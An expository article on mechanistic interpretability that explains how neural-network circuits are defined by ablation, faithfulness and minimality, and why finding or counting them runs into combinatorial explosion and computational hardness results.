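# Counting the circuits in a neural network: why full enumeration fails and what researchers do instead

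## What is a circuit, and what makes one valid and minimal?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its parts. The usual unit of explanation is a circuit, a subset of those parts that can do a particular task about as well as the whole network when all the other parts are switched off. A small circuit leaves researchers with fewer parts to explain.

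A network might contain more than one such subset for the same task, perhaps thousands. Testing every subset of its parts would find them all, but the number of subsets doubles with each added part, so this is feasible only for very small networks. For larger ones, researchers use other methods. What those methods can show about the number of circuits depends on how a circuit is defined, and "about as well as the whole network" leaves much of that definition open.

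### Components and granularity

Researchers describe a network as a graph. The nodes are the operations the network performs, and the edges carry the result of one operation to another. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, the usual nodes are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each position. Heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to a running total that later nodes take as input, so each node has an edge to every node downstream of it, not just those in the next layer.

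A circuit is a subset of a network's components, where a component is any unit the researcher can keep or remove. The researcher is free to choose the size of that unit, called the granularity. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) treats GPT-2 small, a much-studied language model, as a graph of 156 nodes (144 heads and 12 MLP blocks) and 32,491 edges, so a circuit can be a subset of either the nodes or the edges. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a finer unit, the single neuron.

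Translating between node-level and edge-level circuits requires a convention. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, treats keeping a node as equivalent to keeping all its outgoing edges, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). This loses information, because two heads can both matter to a task even when the edge between them does not.

### Three ways to remove a component

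Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that carries less information about the input. The output can't simply be deleted, because later components still need a value to compute with. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on one other input.

The field's standard example shows why these are not interchangeable. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small does indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". To do this, it is enough to note the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

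Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant offset. So they replaced the outputs of ablated heads with their averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average still carries the information that a name belongs here, but not which name. Unlike zero ablation, mean ablation therefore gives every candidate circuit part of the answer.

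Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude from cases like this that the ablation method is part of the task. They demonstrate this in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes, at each position, the share of characters so far that are x's. One edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces the edge's value with its value on another input, which is identical, so the edge is dispensable. Zero ablation removes the position information, which makes the edge necessary. Earlier researchers had tested circuit-finding algorithms that used resampling, but scored them against the correct circuit for zero ablation, so the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When scored against the correct circuit for the ablation they used, all three algorithms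 recovered it perfectly.

### Faithfulness

A circuit is faithful, or valid, if its output matches the full model's on the task within a stated tolerance. Write *G* for the full set of components, *C* for a candidate circuit, and f_C(x) for the output on input *x* when everything outside *C* is ablated. A typical test is then

$$\text{average over } x \text{ in } D \text{ of } \; d\big(f_C(x),\, f_G(x)\big) \;\le\; \tau$$

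where *D* is the task data, *d* is the measure of how far apart two outputs are, and τ is the tolerance. The ablation is the fourth ingredient, hidden inside f_C. Given all four, every subset of components either passes or fails. Change any of them and different subsets may pass, so any count of circuits is a count relative to these four choices.

For IOI, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the model favours "Mary" over "John" by subtracting the raw score it assigns to "John" from the one it assigns to "Mary". The difference averages 3.56 for the full model and 0.46 less for a circuit of 26 attention heads. The circuit therefore retains 87% of the full model's difference, though whether that is enough is a matter of judgment.

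Miller and colleagues rescored the same circuit under other reasonable settings. Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% when they also respected the token positions that the circuit specifies. Ablating with resampled activations instead of average ones gave lower scores. Calculating the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a substantially higher figure than averaging first and then calculating the percentage.

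A circuit can be faithful on a set of prompts as a whole but not on part of it, because most tests average over the prompts and errors in opposite directions can cancel. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) states that a circuit which is faithful on a distribution of prompts is also faithful on any part of it, to the same tolerance, but this is true only if the test requires a match on every prompt. Errors do seem to cancel in the IOI circuit. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

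A circuit can outperform the full model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes one with 189 heads that does better at its task than the intact network, which means that the heads left out hinder the task on balance. *MIB* scores circuits in two ways. One score measures how well the circuit performs the task, and the other measures how closely it matches the model's behavior, whether the model is good or bad at the task. The definition above uses the second standard, so outperforming the model counts as an error, just as underperforming does.

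The tolerance has its own effect. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* compares how many edges two models need for IOI, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on adversarial inputs. At 85% faithfulness they tie. Past that point the ordinary model needs a much larger circuit to close the remaining gap, so a researcher who stopped at 85% would see no difference between them. (*MIB* avoids picking a threshold at all by averaging over many circuit sizes. That is sensible for ranking methods, but it is no help for counting, which needs a yes or a no for each subset.)

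### Four grades of minimality

The whole network is trivially faithful to itself, and many large subsets that contain useless components are usually faithful to it too. Counting all of them would tell us little, so researchers look for minimal circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of "minimal", from weakest to strongest.

A faithful circuit is quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component whose removal breaks faithfulness. It is locally minimal if this is true of every component in it. It is subset-minimal if no proper subset of it is faithful, meaning that removing several components at once also breaks faithfulness. It is cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit in the network has fewer components.

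Their example is small enough to work through completely. The network takes two bits, x1 and x2, and has six components:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

The output is the XOR of all six. XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, so anything that occurs twice cancels. The two copies of x1 cancel, v4 and v5 cancel, and v6 contributes nothing, so the network computes x2. Removing a component means setting it to 0. A subset is faithful if it outputs x2 on all four possible inputs.

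There are 2⁶ = 64 subsets. For a subset to output x2, the copies of x1 in it must cancel and the copies of x2 must not. If v1 is in, v4 and v5 must be both in or both out, and so must v2 and v3, which gives four combinations. If v1 is out, x2 must come from exactly one of v4 and v5, and exactly one of v2 and v3 must be in to cancel the x1 that comes with it, which gives four more. Including v6 has no effect, so the eight combinations double to 16 faithful circuits.

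| Grade | Number | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 16 | every faithful circuit |
| Locally minimal | 8 | {v1}, {v1,v2,v3}, {v1,v4,v5}, {v1,v2,v3,v4,v5}, {v2,v4}, {v2,v5}, {v3,v4}, {v3,v5} |
| Subset-minimal | 5 | {v1}, {v2,v4}, {v2,v5}, {v3,v4}, {v3,v5} |
| Cardinally minimal | 1 | {v1} |

Quasi-minimality excludes nothing here, because every faithful circuit has at least one component that it needs to stay faithful. Local minimality excludes only the eight circuits that contain v6, since removing any one of v1 to v5 always changes the output. Hadad and colleagues present the circuit {v1,v2,v3,v4,v5} as only quasi-minimal, but it is locally minimal by their own definition. Without v2, for instance, it computes x1 XOR x2. It fails the subset test because removing v2 and v3 together leaves the output unchanged.

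From here on, "minimal" without qualification means subset-minimal. The weaker grades allow circuits with unnecessary components. Cardinal minimality is too strict for counting, because in this example it would include only one circuit and exclude four others that also work and have no unnecessary components.

### Adding a component can break a circuit

Adding components to a faithful circuit can unexpectedly make it unfaithful. In the example, {v1} computes x2 and is faithful, but {v1,v2} computes x1 XOR x2 and is not. Adding v3 makes the circuit faithful again, adding v4 breaks it, and adding v5 repairs it.

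A faithfulness test is monotone if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. With a monotone test, locally minimal and subset-minimal circuits are the same thing. Suppose a circuit *C* has a smaller faithful circuit inside it. Removing any component of *C* that the smaller circuit lacks leaves a circuit that still contains the smaller one, so it is faithful by monotonicity, and *C* is not locally minimal. Checking components one at a time is therefore enough to show that a faithful circuit is subset-minimal. Without monotonicity, this check can wrongly accept circuits, and the three it wrongly accepts here account for the difference between the 8 and the 5 in the table.

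XOR is an extreme case, but cancellation is fairly common. In a LessWrong post on how Wang and colleagues evaluate circuits, Niels and Iván give an example that uses addition. One node does the task, and two others always output +1 and −1. Zeroing out just one of those two makes the sum wrong, but zeroing out both leaves it correct.

Adding heads can also lower a circuit's faithfulness in a real language model. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies off-by-one addition, in which every sum in the prompt's examples is one too high. The first circuit it found scored 78.4% on faithfulness. Adding six heads raised the score to 89%, but adding a seventh lowered it to 82%. If a valid circuit must score at least 85%, the seventh head makes the circuit invalid.

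Some of this comes from testing on too little data. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a small circuit may compute quite a different function from the model and still give the right value on one prompt. Adding edges then brings the circuit closer to the model overall but further from it on that prompt. Testing on more prompts should help with this, but it won't help with real cancellation, which occurs in the XOR test even though that test already covers every possible input.

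Hadad and colleagues prove that one kind of test is monotone. It requires the circuit to work whatever values the removed components take, within a range that includes their values on the task's inputs and every mixture of values from different inputs. Putting a component back only restricts it to values the test already allowed, so a circuit that passed still passes. However, this test is much harder to pass, as the example of the same six components shows.

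| Change to the test | Faithful | Minimal | Minimal circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 5 | {v1} and the four pairs |
| Task data: only inputs with x1 = 0 | 32 | 3 | {v1}, {v4}, {v5} |
| Ablation: each removed component takes its value on its own, separately chosen input, and the output must be right for every choice | 2 | 1 | {v1,v2,v3,v4,v5} |
| Output measure: compare only the average output over the four inputs | 48 | 5 | {v1}, {v2}, {v3}, {v4}, {v5} |
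| Tolerance: allow errors on half of the inputs | 64 | 1 | the empty set |

Every row describes the same network. The harsher ablation is monotone and leaves a single minimal circuit, which contains every component that has any effect. Comparing averages again gives five minimal circuits, but four of them are wrong on half of the inputs. The number of minimal circuits also depends on granularity. If v2 and v3 are treated as one component, they always cancel each other, so the four pairs are no longer available and {v1} is the only minimal circuit.

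### Why the number matters

A network can have more than one circuit for the same task, though papers speak of "the" circuit for a task such as IOI. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, argue that the field has taken uniqueness for granted, and their tests on very small networks found several circuits with zero error for the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists non-uniqueness among the reasons why a discovered circuit may fail to identify the mechanism behind a behaviour. If there are several circuits, an explanation built on one of them describes only one way the network can do the task, and the network may still do the task after that circuit is disabled.

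Wang and colleagues found that knocking out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output reduced performance by only 5%, because other heads took over. They illustrate this redundancy with a model that runs two identical, separate circuits in parallel and succeeds if either of them does. Each circuit is faithful alone, so they also require completeness, meaning that a circuit should keep behaving like the model when the same components are knocked out of both the circuit and the model. Only the two circuits together meet this requirement.

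They also call the combined circuit minimal, since each part of it matters once the other is removed. By the definition used here, it isn't minimal because it contains two smaller circuits that are. The published IOI circuit isn't minimal either. Wang and colleagues compare it with a simpler version that leaves out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. The simpler version is closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46, so any tolerance that accepts all 26 heads also accepts this smaller set. The IOI circuit is therefore best read as an attempt to list everything involved in the task. It doesn't establish how many minimal circuits exist within it or elsewhere in the model.

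Multiplicity here means that a network has more than one minimal circuit for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* defines non-uniqueness as the existence of two distinct faithful circuits. {v1} and {v1,v6} meet that definition even though v6 is useless, but they don't count as multiplicity here because {v1,v6} isn't minimal. The paper also gives a stronger definition, which requires the two circuits to share few edges.

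Even so, the five minimal circuits in the XOR network give only two different explanations. {v1} reads x2 directly, while the four pairs all recover it by cancelling x1 out of x1 XOR x2. The pairs differ only in which of two identical copies they use.

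## How many candidate circuits are there, and how many of them can be minimal?

The difficulty of listing every minimal circuit by brute force depends on the number of candidates, the time each test takes, and the length of the resulting list. A network might have few minimal circuits but too many candidates to test, or a manageable number of candidates that each take a long time to test.

### The number of candidates

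Each component is either in a candidate circuit or out of it, so *n* components give 2ⁿ candidates, including the empty set and the whole network.

Méloux and colleagues ran their enumerations on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. Each network had two inputs, two hidden layers of *k* neurons each and, in the simplest case, one output. With one output, there are 2*k* edges into the first hidden layer, *k*² between the hidden layers and *k* into the output, or *k*² + 3*k* in total. The table compares these networks with GPT-2 small, assuming each test takes one millisecond.

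| Components | Number | Subsets | Time to test all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges of the MLP, *k* = 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| Edges of the MLP, *k* = 3 | 18 | 262,144 | 4 minutes |
| Edges of the MLP, *k* = 4 | 28 | 268 million | 3 days |
| Any 30 components | 30 | 1.07 billion | 12 days |
| Edges of the MLP, *k* = 5 | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 35 years |
| Attention heads of GPT-2 small | 144 | 2 × 10⁴³ | 7 × 10³² years |
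| Edges of GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 6 × 10⁹⁷⁸⁰ | 2 × 10⁹⁷⁷⁰ years |

Faster hardware doesn't help much. Since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000, a thousandfold speed-up allows only ten more components in the same time. A billionfold speed-up allows thirty more, and enumerating every subset of the 144 heads would still take 7 × 10²³ years.

The edge count for GPT-2 small depends on how edges into attention heads are counted. A head takes three inputs (the query, key and value), and *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier work in giving each input its own edges. A head in the first layer receives only the embedded text, and each layer adds 13 sources (12 heads and an MLP block) for later layers. Over the 12 layers, this gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output, for a total of 32,491. This total is consistent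 with the circuit sizes in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, which lists 1,158 edges as 3.56% of the graph. With one edge per pair of nodes instead of three into each head, the total would be 11,611, which still allows about 10³⁴⁹⁵ subsets.

Larger models and finer units increase the number of candidate circuits. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats the same head at different positions in the text as different nodes. On one version of IOI, this gives GPT-2 small about 593,000 edges on average, and Llama-3-8B about 25.7 million.

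Some candidates can be dismissed without a test. In the small MLPs, an edge into a neuron with no route to the output can't affect the answer. Suppose a researcher considers only subsets in which every edge lies on a path from an input to the output. Each neuron in the first hidden layer is then either absent or has one of 3 possible sets of incoming edges and one of 2ᵏ − 1 possible sets of outgoing edges. These choices also determine which edges to the output must be present, so the number of non-empty candidates is

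$$\big(1 + 3(2^k - 1)\big)^k - 1$$

For *k* = 5, this count is 7.3 billion instead of 1.1 trillion, and the search takes 85 days instead of 35 years. The rule also discards edges that carry only a constant, which could matter if the neurons have bias terms. Although the rule makes the search much faster at a given size, the search still quickly becomes infeasible as the network grows. Adding one neuron to each hidden layer raises the time to about 1,500 years.

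### Limiting the size

If researchers only want small circuits, they can test only small subsets. The number of subsets of *s* components out of *n* is the binomial coefficient C(*n*, *s*). For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, with the MLP blocks left intact, the counts are as follows.

| Heads in the circuit | Sets of that size | Time at 1 ms per test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,296 | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 487,344 | 8 minutes |
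| 4 | 17 million | 5 hours |
| 5 | 481 million | 6 days |
| 6 | 11 billion | 4 months |
| 10 | 7.7 × 10¹⁴ | 24,000 years |
| 26 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁷ years |

A complete search up to five heads would find every minimal circuit of that size or smaller. It would also show that they are minimal, because it covers all of their subsets. This works even if the test is not monotone. But the search would provide no information about larger circuits, and the published IOI circuit has 26 heads. The search might miss the smallest faithful circuit even if that circuit were less than half that size.

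A loose limit on circuit size rules out few candidates, because most subsets contain about half of the components. In their main experiments, Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's components, so they describe their counts as lower bounds. In a network with 40 edges, more than 99% of all edge subsets meet that condition. The limit has to be far below half of the network to make a large difference.

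### The cost of one test

One millisecond is optimistic for a language model because a faithfulness test has to run the circuit on enough prompts to represent the task. The number of model runs is the number of subsets multiplied by the number of prompts. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports testing every subset of groups of seven to nine neurons, using 100 prompts for each group. Nine neurons have 512 subsets, which gives 51,200 combinations of subset and prompt.

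For large models, even one test per edge can be too many. Bhaskar and colleagues call this prohibitive for CodeLlama-13B. If each test took one second, testing the removal of each of the model's 3.88 million edges would take 45 days and cover only a tiny fraction of the possible subsets.

The time also depends on how strong a guarantee the test must give. Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in image classifiers by removing components one at a time. When they checked faithfulness on sampled inputs, a search took less than a second on average. When they used formal verification, which proves that a circuit stays within the tolerance for every input in a continuous region around the samples, a search took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, depending on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, verification made the search about 13,000 times slower. With that slowdown, testing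 all subsets of 30 components would take over 400 years instead of 12 days.

The test on sampled inputs was much less reliable. Across the four datasets, only 10% to 47% of the circuits found with it remained faithful throughout the region surrounding those inputs. An exhaustive search using this test would therefore give an exact count of the circuits that pass on the samples, but many of those might fail on slightly different inputs.

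### How many circuits can be minimal

Most faithful circuits aren't minimal, so there are fewer minimal circuits than candidates. No minimal circuit can contain another, because the larger one would then have a faithful proper subset. Mathematicians call a collection of sets with this property an antichain.

Sperner's theorem, from 1928, gives the largest possible size of an antichain. For *n* components, this size is C(*n*, *n*/2), the number of sets that contain half of them, with *n*/2 rounded down if *n* is odd.

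To prove this bound, we add the components one at a time in a random order, starting from the empty set. Each set along the way contains all the earlier ones, so at most one of them can belong to the antichain. A particular set of *s* components appears along the way with probability 1/C(*n*, *s*), which is at least 1/C(*n*, *n*/2). Because no two members of the antichain can appear in the same ordering, their probabilities add up to at most 1. The antichain therefore has at most C(*n*, *n*/2) members.

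The cap on minimal circuits is 924 for 12 components and 3,432 for 14, but the actual number can be much lower. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons for each of ten questions. A subset counted if zeroing it had more than half the effect of zeroing all 12. By this test, each question had between 15 and 306 minimal sets. The six-component XOR network has five minimal circuits, against a cap of 20.

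The theorem is not much help for larger networks. It caps the number of minimal circuits at about 138 billion for 40 components and 1.5 × 10⁴² for 144, which is still about 7% of all subsets. The cap is considerably lower if the circuits are known to be small. If no minimal circuit had more than ten of the 144 heads, the same proof would cap their number at 7.7 × 10¹⁴, the number of possible sets of ten heads.

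### When the answer is too long to list

A network can have exponentially many minimal circuits, yet far fewer than Sperner's cap. Suppose it has 40 components in 20 pairs. The two components in each pair are interchangeable, the task requires at least one from every pair, and including both does no harm. A minimal circuit then contains exactly one component from each pair. With two choices for each pair, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 minimal circuits, all with 20 components. Pairing *n* components in this way gives 2^(n/2) minimal circuits.

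The XOR network is a small example of this, since each of its four two-component circuits contains one of v2 and v3 and one of v4 and v5. If the 144 heads of GPT-2 small formed 72 interchangeable pairs, there would be 4.7 × 10²¹ minimal circuits. Even if they had all been found already, printing them at one per millisecond would take about 150 billion years.

That is an extreme case, and redundancy in real models is less regular. For example, Wang and colleagues' backup heads mostly take over only after the usual heads have been knocked out. But the extreme case shows that a faster search can't always make a complete list feasible, since any method needs at least enough time to write the list.

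A long list of circuits can have a short description. In the example, twenty statements of the form "either of these two components" specify all 1,048,576 circuits, and they are more informative than the list because they show which components are interchangeable. This works only because the circuits follow a regular pattern. Other collections of minimal circuits may have no description much shorter than the full list.

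### What is lost without monotonicity

With a monotone test, researchers can skip many candidates. If a set fails, all of its subsets fail too. For example, if a 40-component network fails when one component is removed, all 2³⁹ subsets without that component must also fail, so one test eliminates half of the candidates. A success rules out every larger set that contains the faithful one, because those sets are faithful but not minimal.

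Without monotonicity, a failed test rules out only the set that failed. In the XOR network, removing any one of v1 to v5 breaks faithfulness, while removing v6 does not. A researcher who wrongly assumed monotonicity would conclude from these six tests that v1 to v5 are all indispensable and that {v1,v2,v3,v4,v5} is the only minimal circuit. They would miss all five of the actual minimal circuits.

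Without monotonicity, checking whether a single circuit is minimal can also take far more tests. With a monotone test, a circuit of 26 heads needs only 26 tests, one with each head removed. Otherwise, the researcher may have to test all 67 million proper subsets, which would take about 19 hours at one millisecond each. The 1,158-edge circuit in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* has about 4 × 10³⁴⁸ subsets.

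Hadad and colleagues' provably monotone test would make it safe to skip candidates again, but it relies on formal verification, so researchers would be running fewer, very slow tests instead of many fast ones.

Even with a monotone test, confirming that a short list of minimal circuits is complete can take a long time. Take the 40 components in 20 pairs again, but suppose that the two members of a pair work only together and that any complete pair can do the whole task. There are only 20 minimal circuits, one for each pair. To be sure there are no others, a researcher has to rule out all 2²⁰ sets that contain exactly one member of each pair. Each set needs its own test, because it could be faithful even if every other subset gave the same result, and the test would still be monotone.

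A million tests take about 17 minutes at one millisecond each, compared with 35 years for all 2⁴⁰ subsets. But the number of tests doubles with every added pair, and no method that learns about the network only by testing subsets can avoid this. A method that also examined the network's weights might need fewer tests.

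## Could a cleverer algorithm avoid the exhaustive search?

A huge number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard. Suppose an engineer wants to link 20 towns with as little cable as possible. There are 20¹⁸ (about 2.6 × 10²³) ways to link them all without a loop. The engineer can always find the shortest network by going through the 190 pairs of towns from closest to farthest and laying a cable whenever the two towns aren't yet connected, even indirectly. A formula also gives the exact number of loop-free networks without listing them.

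In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) ask whether circuits allow similar shortcuts. For most of the questions they settle, there is almost certainly no shortcut that works on every network.

They study multilayer perceptrons and treat each neuron as a component. They call a faithful circuit a sufficient circuit and require its output to match the full network's exactly. A local circuit must match on inputs the researcher supplies (a single input in the formal problem), while a global circuit must match on every possible input.

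### Finding a small circuit

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. The question "Does this network have a sufficient circuit of at most 50 neurons for this input?" is in NP because, given such a circuit, we can count its neurons and run it.

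A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a local sufficient circuit within a size limit is NP-complete. They do this with a reduction, a recipe that converts any instance of a known NP-hard problem into a circuit problem. The known problem is Clique, which asks whether a graph has *k* vertices that all have edges to one another. In outline, the recipe builds a network with four layers:

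- one input neuron, which is on
- one neuron for each vertex, which passes the signal on
- one neuron for each edge, which fires only if the neurons for both of its endpoints do
- one output neuron, which fires if at least *k*(*k* − 1)/2 edge neurons do, since that is the number of edges in a clique of *k* vertices

The size limit is *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + 2 neurons, just enough for the input, the output, the required number of edge neurons and *k* vertex neurons. A circuit therefore fits only if some *k* vertices have all those edges among them, which makes them a clique.

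For example, a search for a clique of three among four vertices a, b, c and d has a limit of 8 neurons. If the edges are ab, bc, ac and cd, then the input, the output, and the neurons for a, b, c and the three edges between them form a circuit of exactly 8 neurons. If the edges form a square (ab, bc, cd and da), any three edges touch all four vertices, so the smallest circuit has 9 neurons. A fast algorithm for finding small circuits would therefore also find cliques quickly.

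Because the local problem is NP-complete, a researcher can efficiently translate it into satisfiability (SAT), the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula is true. SAT is NP-complete too, but existing solvers work reasonably well on many practical instances, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest borrowing the solvers' techniques.

### Circuits that work on every input

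A global circuit is hard even to check, because a network with 100 binary inputs has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, too many to run one by one. Finding one means asking whether there is a circuit whose outputs match the network's for every input. Problems of this "is there one that works for all" form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a global sufficient circuit within a size limit is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is in this class and at least as hard as any other problem in it. It would probably remain hard even for someone who could solve NP problems instantly, so the efficient translation into SAT is almost certainly unavailable.

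They suggest that this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset fail elsewhere. A simpler explanation is that a circuit can be faithful on some inputs and not on others, however hard it was to find.

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, measures an example in a model's inputs rather than its internal components. The model classifies images of digits divided into 16 blocks. Eleven of the blocks are enough to determine every prediction on 510 held-out inputs, but 15 are necessary across all 4.3 billion combinations of block values. Simas also proves that checking whether a single input is dispensable can be coNP-complete. coNP-completeness is the counterpart of NP-completeness for problems where a fast algorithm can check a counterexample instead of a solution.

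### Keeping some part of the problem small

An exponential running time might be tolerable if the exponent depended only on the size of the circuit, which can be small. Suppose an algorithm could find a circuit of *s* heads among *n* with 2ˢ × *n* tests. For ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, that would be about 147,000 tests, or two and a half minutes at one millisecond each. Testing every set of ten at the same speed would take 24,000 years.

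A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a quantity such as *s* if some algorithm solves it in time that grows exponentially only with that quantity. If the problem is W[1]-hard for *s*, there is almost certainly no such algorithm. Finding a small circuit in a large network may then still require something close to testing every set of that size.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard for the size of the circuit. It remains so even if the following are all small as well:

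- the depth of the network
- its numbers of inputs and outputs
- its largest weight and bias
- the depth and width of the circuit

The clique construction explains why. The network always has four layers, one input and one output, and the size of the circuit depends only on *k*. Only the number of neurons in the middle layers grows with the graph.

Adolfi and colleagues find that limiting the total number of neurons does help, as does limiting the depth and width of the whole network together. But a network that meets either condition is small, so exhaustive search would be feasible anyway.

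### Which questions are hard

The table gives their main results for circuits. "Fast" means they found a fast algorithm, and "open" means they leave the question unanswered.

| Task | On supplied inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit within a size limit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a minimal circuit within a size limit | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a minimal circuit of any size | open | open |
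| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | fast | open |
| Count the sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Count the minimal circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set that shares a neuron with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |

#P is the counting counterpart of NP. It contains problems that ask how many solutions there are, where a fast algorithm can check each one. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as all of these, so a fast algorithm for it could count the solutions of every problem in NP. Counting minimal circuits is #P-hard whether or not there is a size limit. With a limit, keeping the circuits small or the network shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. (Adolfi and colleagues call the global counts #P-complete in their text, but their table claims only that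 they are #P-hard. The weaker claim is safer, since no fast algorithm is known for checking a global circuit.)

It is still unknown whether an algorithm can find one minimal circuit, of any size, without exhaustive search. A minimal circuit always exists, since the whole network is sufficient and any smallest sufficient circuit within it is minimal. The difficulty is finding a circuit and confirming that removing any combination of its components would make it unfaithful.

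Quasi-minimal circuits are easier to find because they need only one neuron whose removal breaks them, and a form of binary search finds such a circuit quickly. But the guarantee is weak, since even the XOR network's faithful circuits with useless components count as quasi-minimal.

The search is still hard when zeros are replaced with values from other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues also study patching, in which the chosen neurons take their values from one input and the rest from another. Finding a small set of neurons that is enough to produce the first input's output is NP-complete when the inputs are supplied. It is also W[2]-hard, and computer scientists believe W[2] is even harder than W[1].

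Some questions do become manageable, such as whether a behaviour survives the removal of any small set of neurons from a shortlist. The computation grows exponentially only with the length of the shortlist, so a researcher can test a short one completely, even in a large network. Finding the neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another is also fast, because the researcher can check each neuron separately.

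### Finding one circuit and counting them all

A network built from a graph illustrates the difference between finding and counting circuits. The network has one neuron for each vertex and one alarm neuron for each edge, and only the vertex neurons can be removed. An alarm fires if neither endpoint of its edge is in the circuit, and the output is right only if no alarm fires. The faithful circuits are then the sets that contain at least one endpoint of every edge, called vertex covers. The test is monotone, because adding vertices to a cover leaves every edge covered.

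Finding one minimal cover is easy. An algorithm can start with all the vertices, go through them once, and drop each one whose removal leaves every edge covered. A vertex kept during the pass is still needed at the end, because the set has only shrunk since then. With *n* vertices, this takes *n* tests.

The result may be far from the smallest cover. Suppose a graph has one central vertex connected to five others. If the algorithm tries to remove the centre first, it succeeds and then has to keep the other five. If it starts with any other vertex, it ends with the centre alone. Both covers are minimal, but the first is five times the size of the second.

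Finding the smallest vertex cover is NP-hard in general, but a simple algorithm finds one at most twice that size. It repeatedly picks an edge with neither endpoint in the cover and adds both endpoints, until every edge is covered. The chosen edges share no vertices, so any cover needs at least one vertex from each, and the algorithm adds only two.

Adolfi and colleagues use a different network based on vertex covers to show that smallest circuits resist close approximation. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest sufficient circuit, or within any percentage the researcher chooses. They also rule out three kinds of algorithm that may occasionally fail:

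- one that is always fast and gives the wrong answer on only a small number of problems
- one that is always fast and gives the right answer to any problem with high probability
- one that is always right and is fast with high probability

These results don't rule out an algorithm with a looser guarantee, such as finding a circuit at most twice the minimum size. Such a circuit would be useful for explaining a behaviour, but finding it would provide little information about how many circuits there are.

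Valiant (1979) showed in *The Complexity of Enumeration and Reliability Problems* that counting the minimal covers is #P-complete, and Adolfi and colleagues rely on this for their own counting results. The paper also addresses counting maximal cliques, which is the same problem in another form. If we remove a graph's original edges and connect every pair of vertices that were not connected before, the vertices outside a maximal clique of the original graph form a minimal cover of the new one.

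Estimating the number doesn't avoid the difficulty. When a graph's vertices fall into two groups and every edge runs between the groups, a fast algorithm can find the smallest cover. But no fast algorithm can reliably estimate the number of minimal covers of such graphs to within a few per cent, unless NP-complete problems have fast randomised algorithms.

Yet it is easy to show that every graph with at least one edge has at least two minimal covers. For any edge, removing just one of its endpoints from the full set of vertices leaves a cover. Reducing the two covers formed this way to minimal ones gives different results, because each lacks one endpoint and must therefore contain the other.

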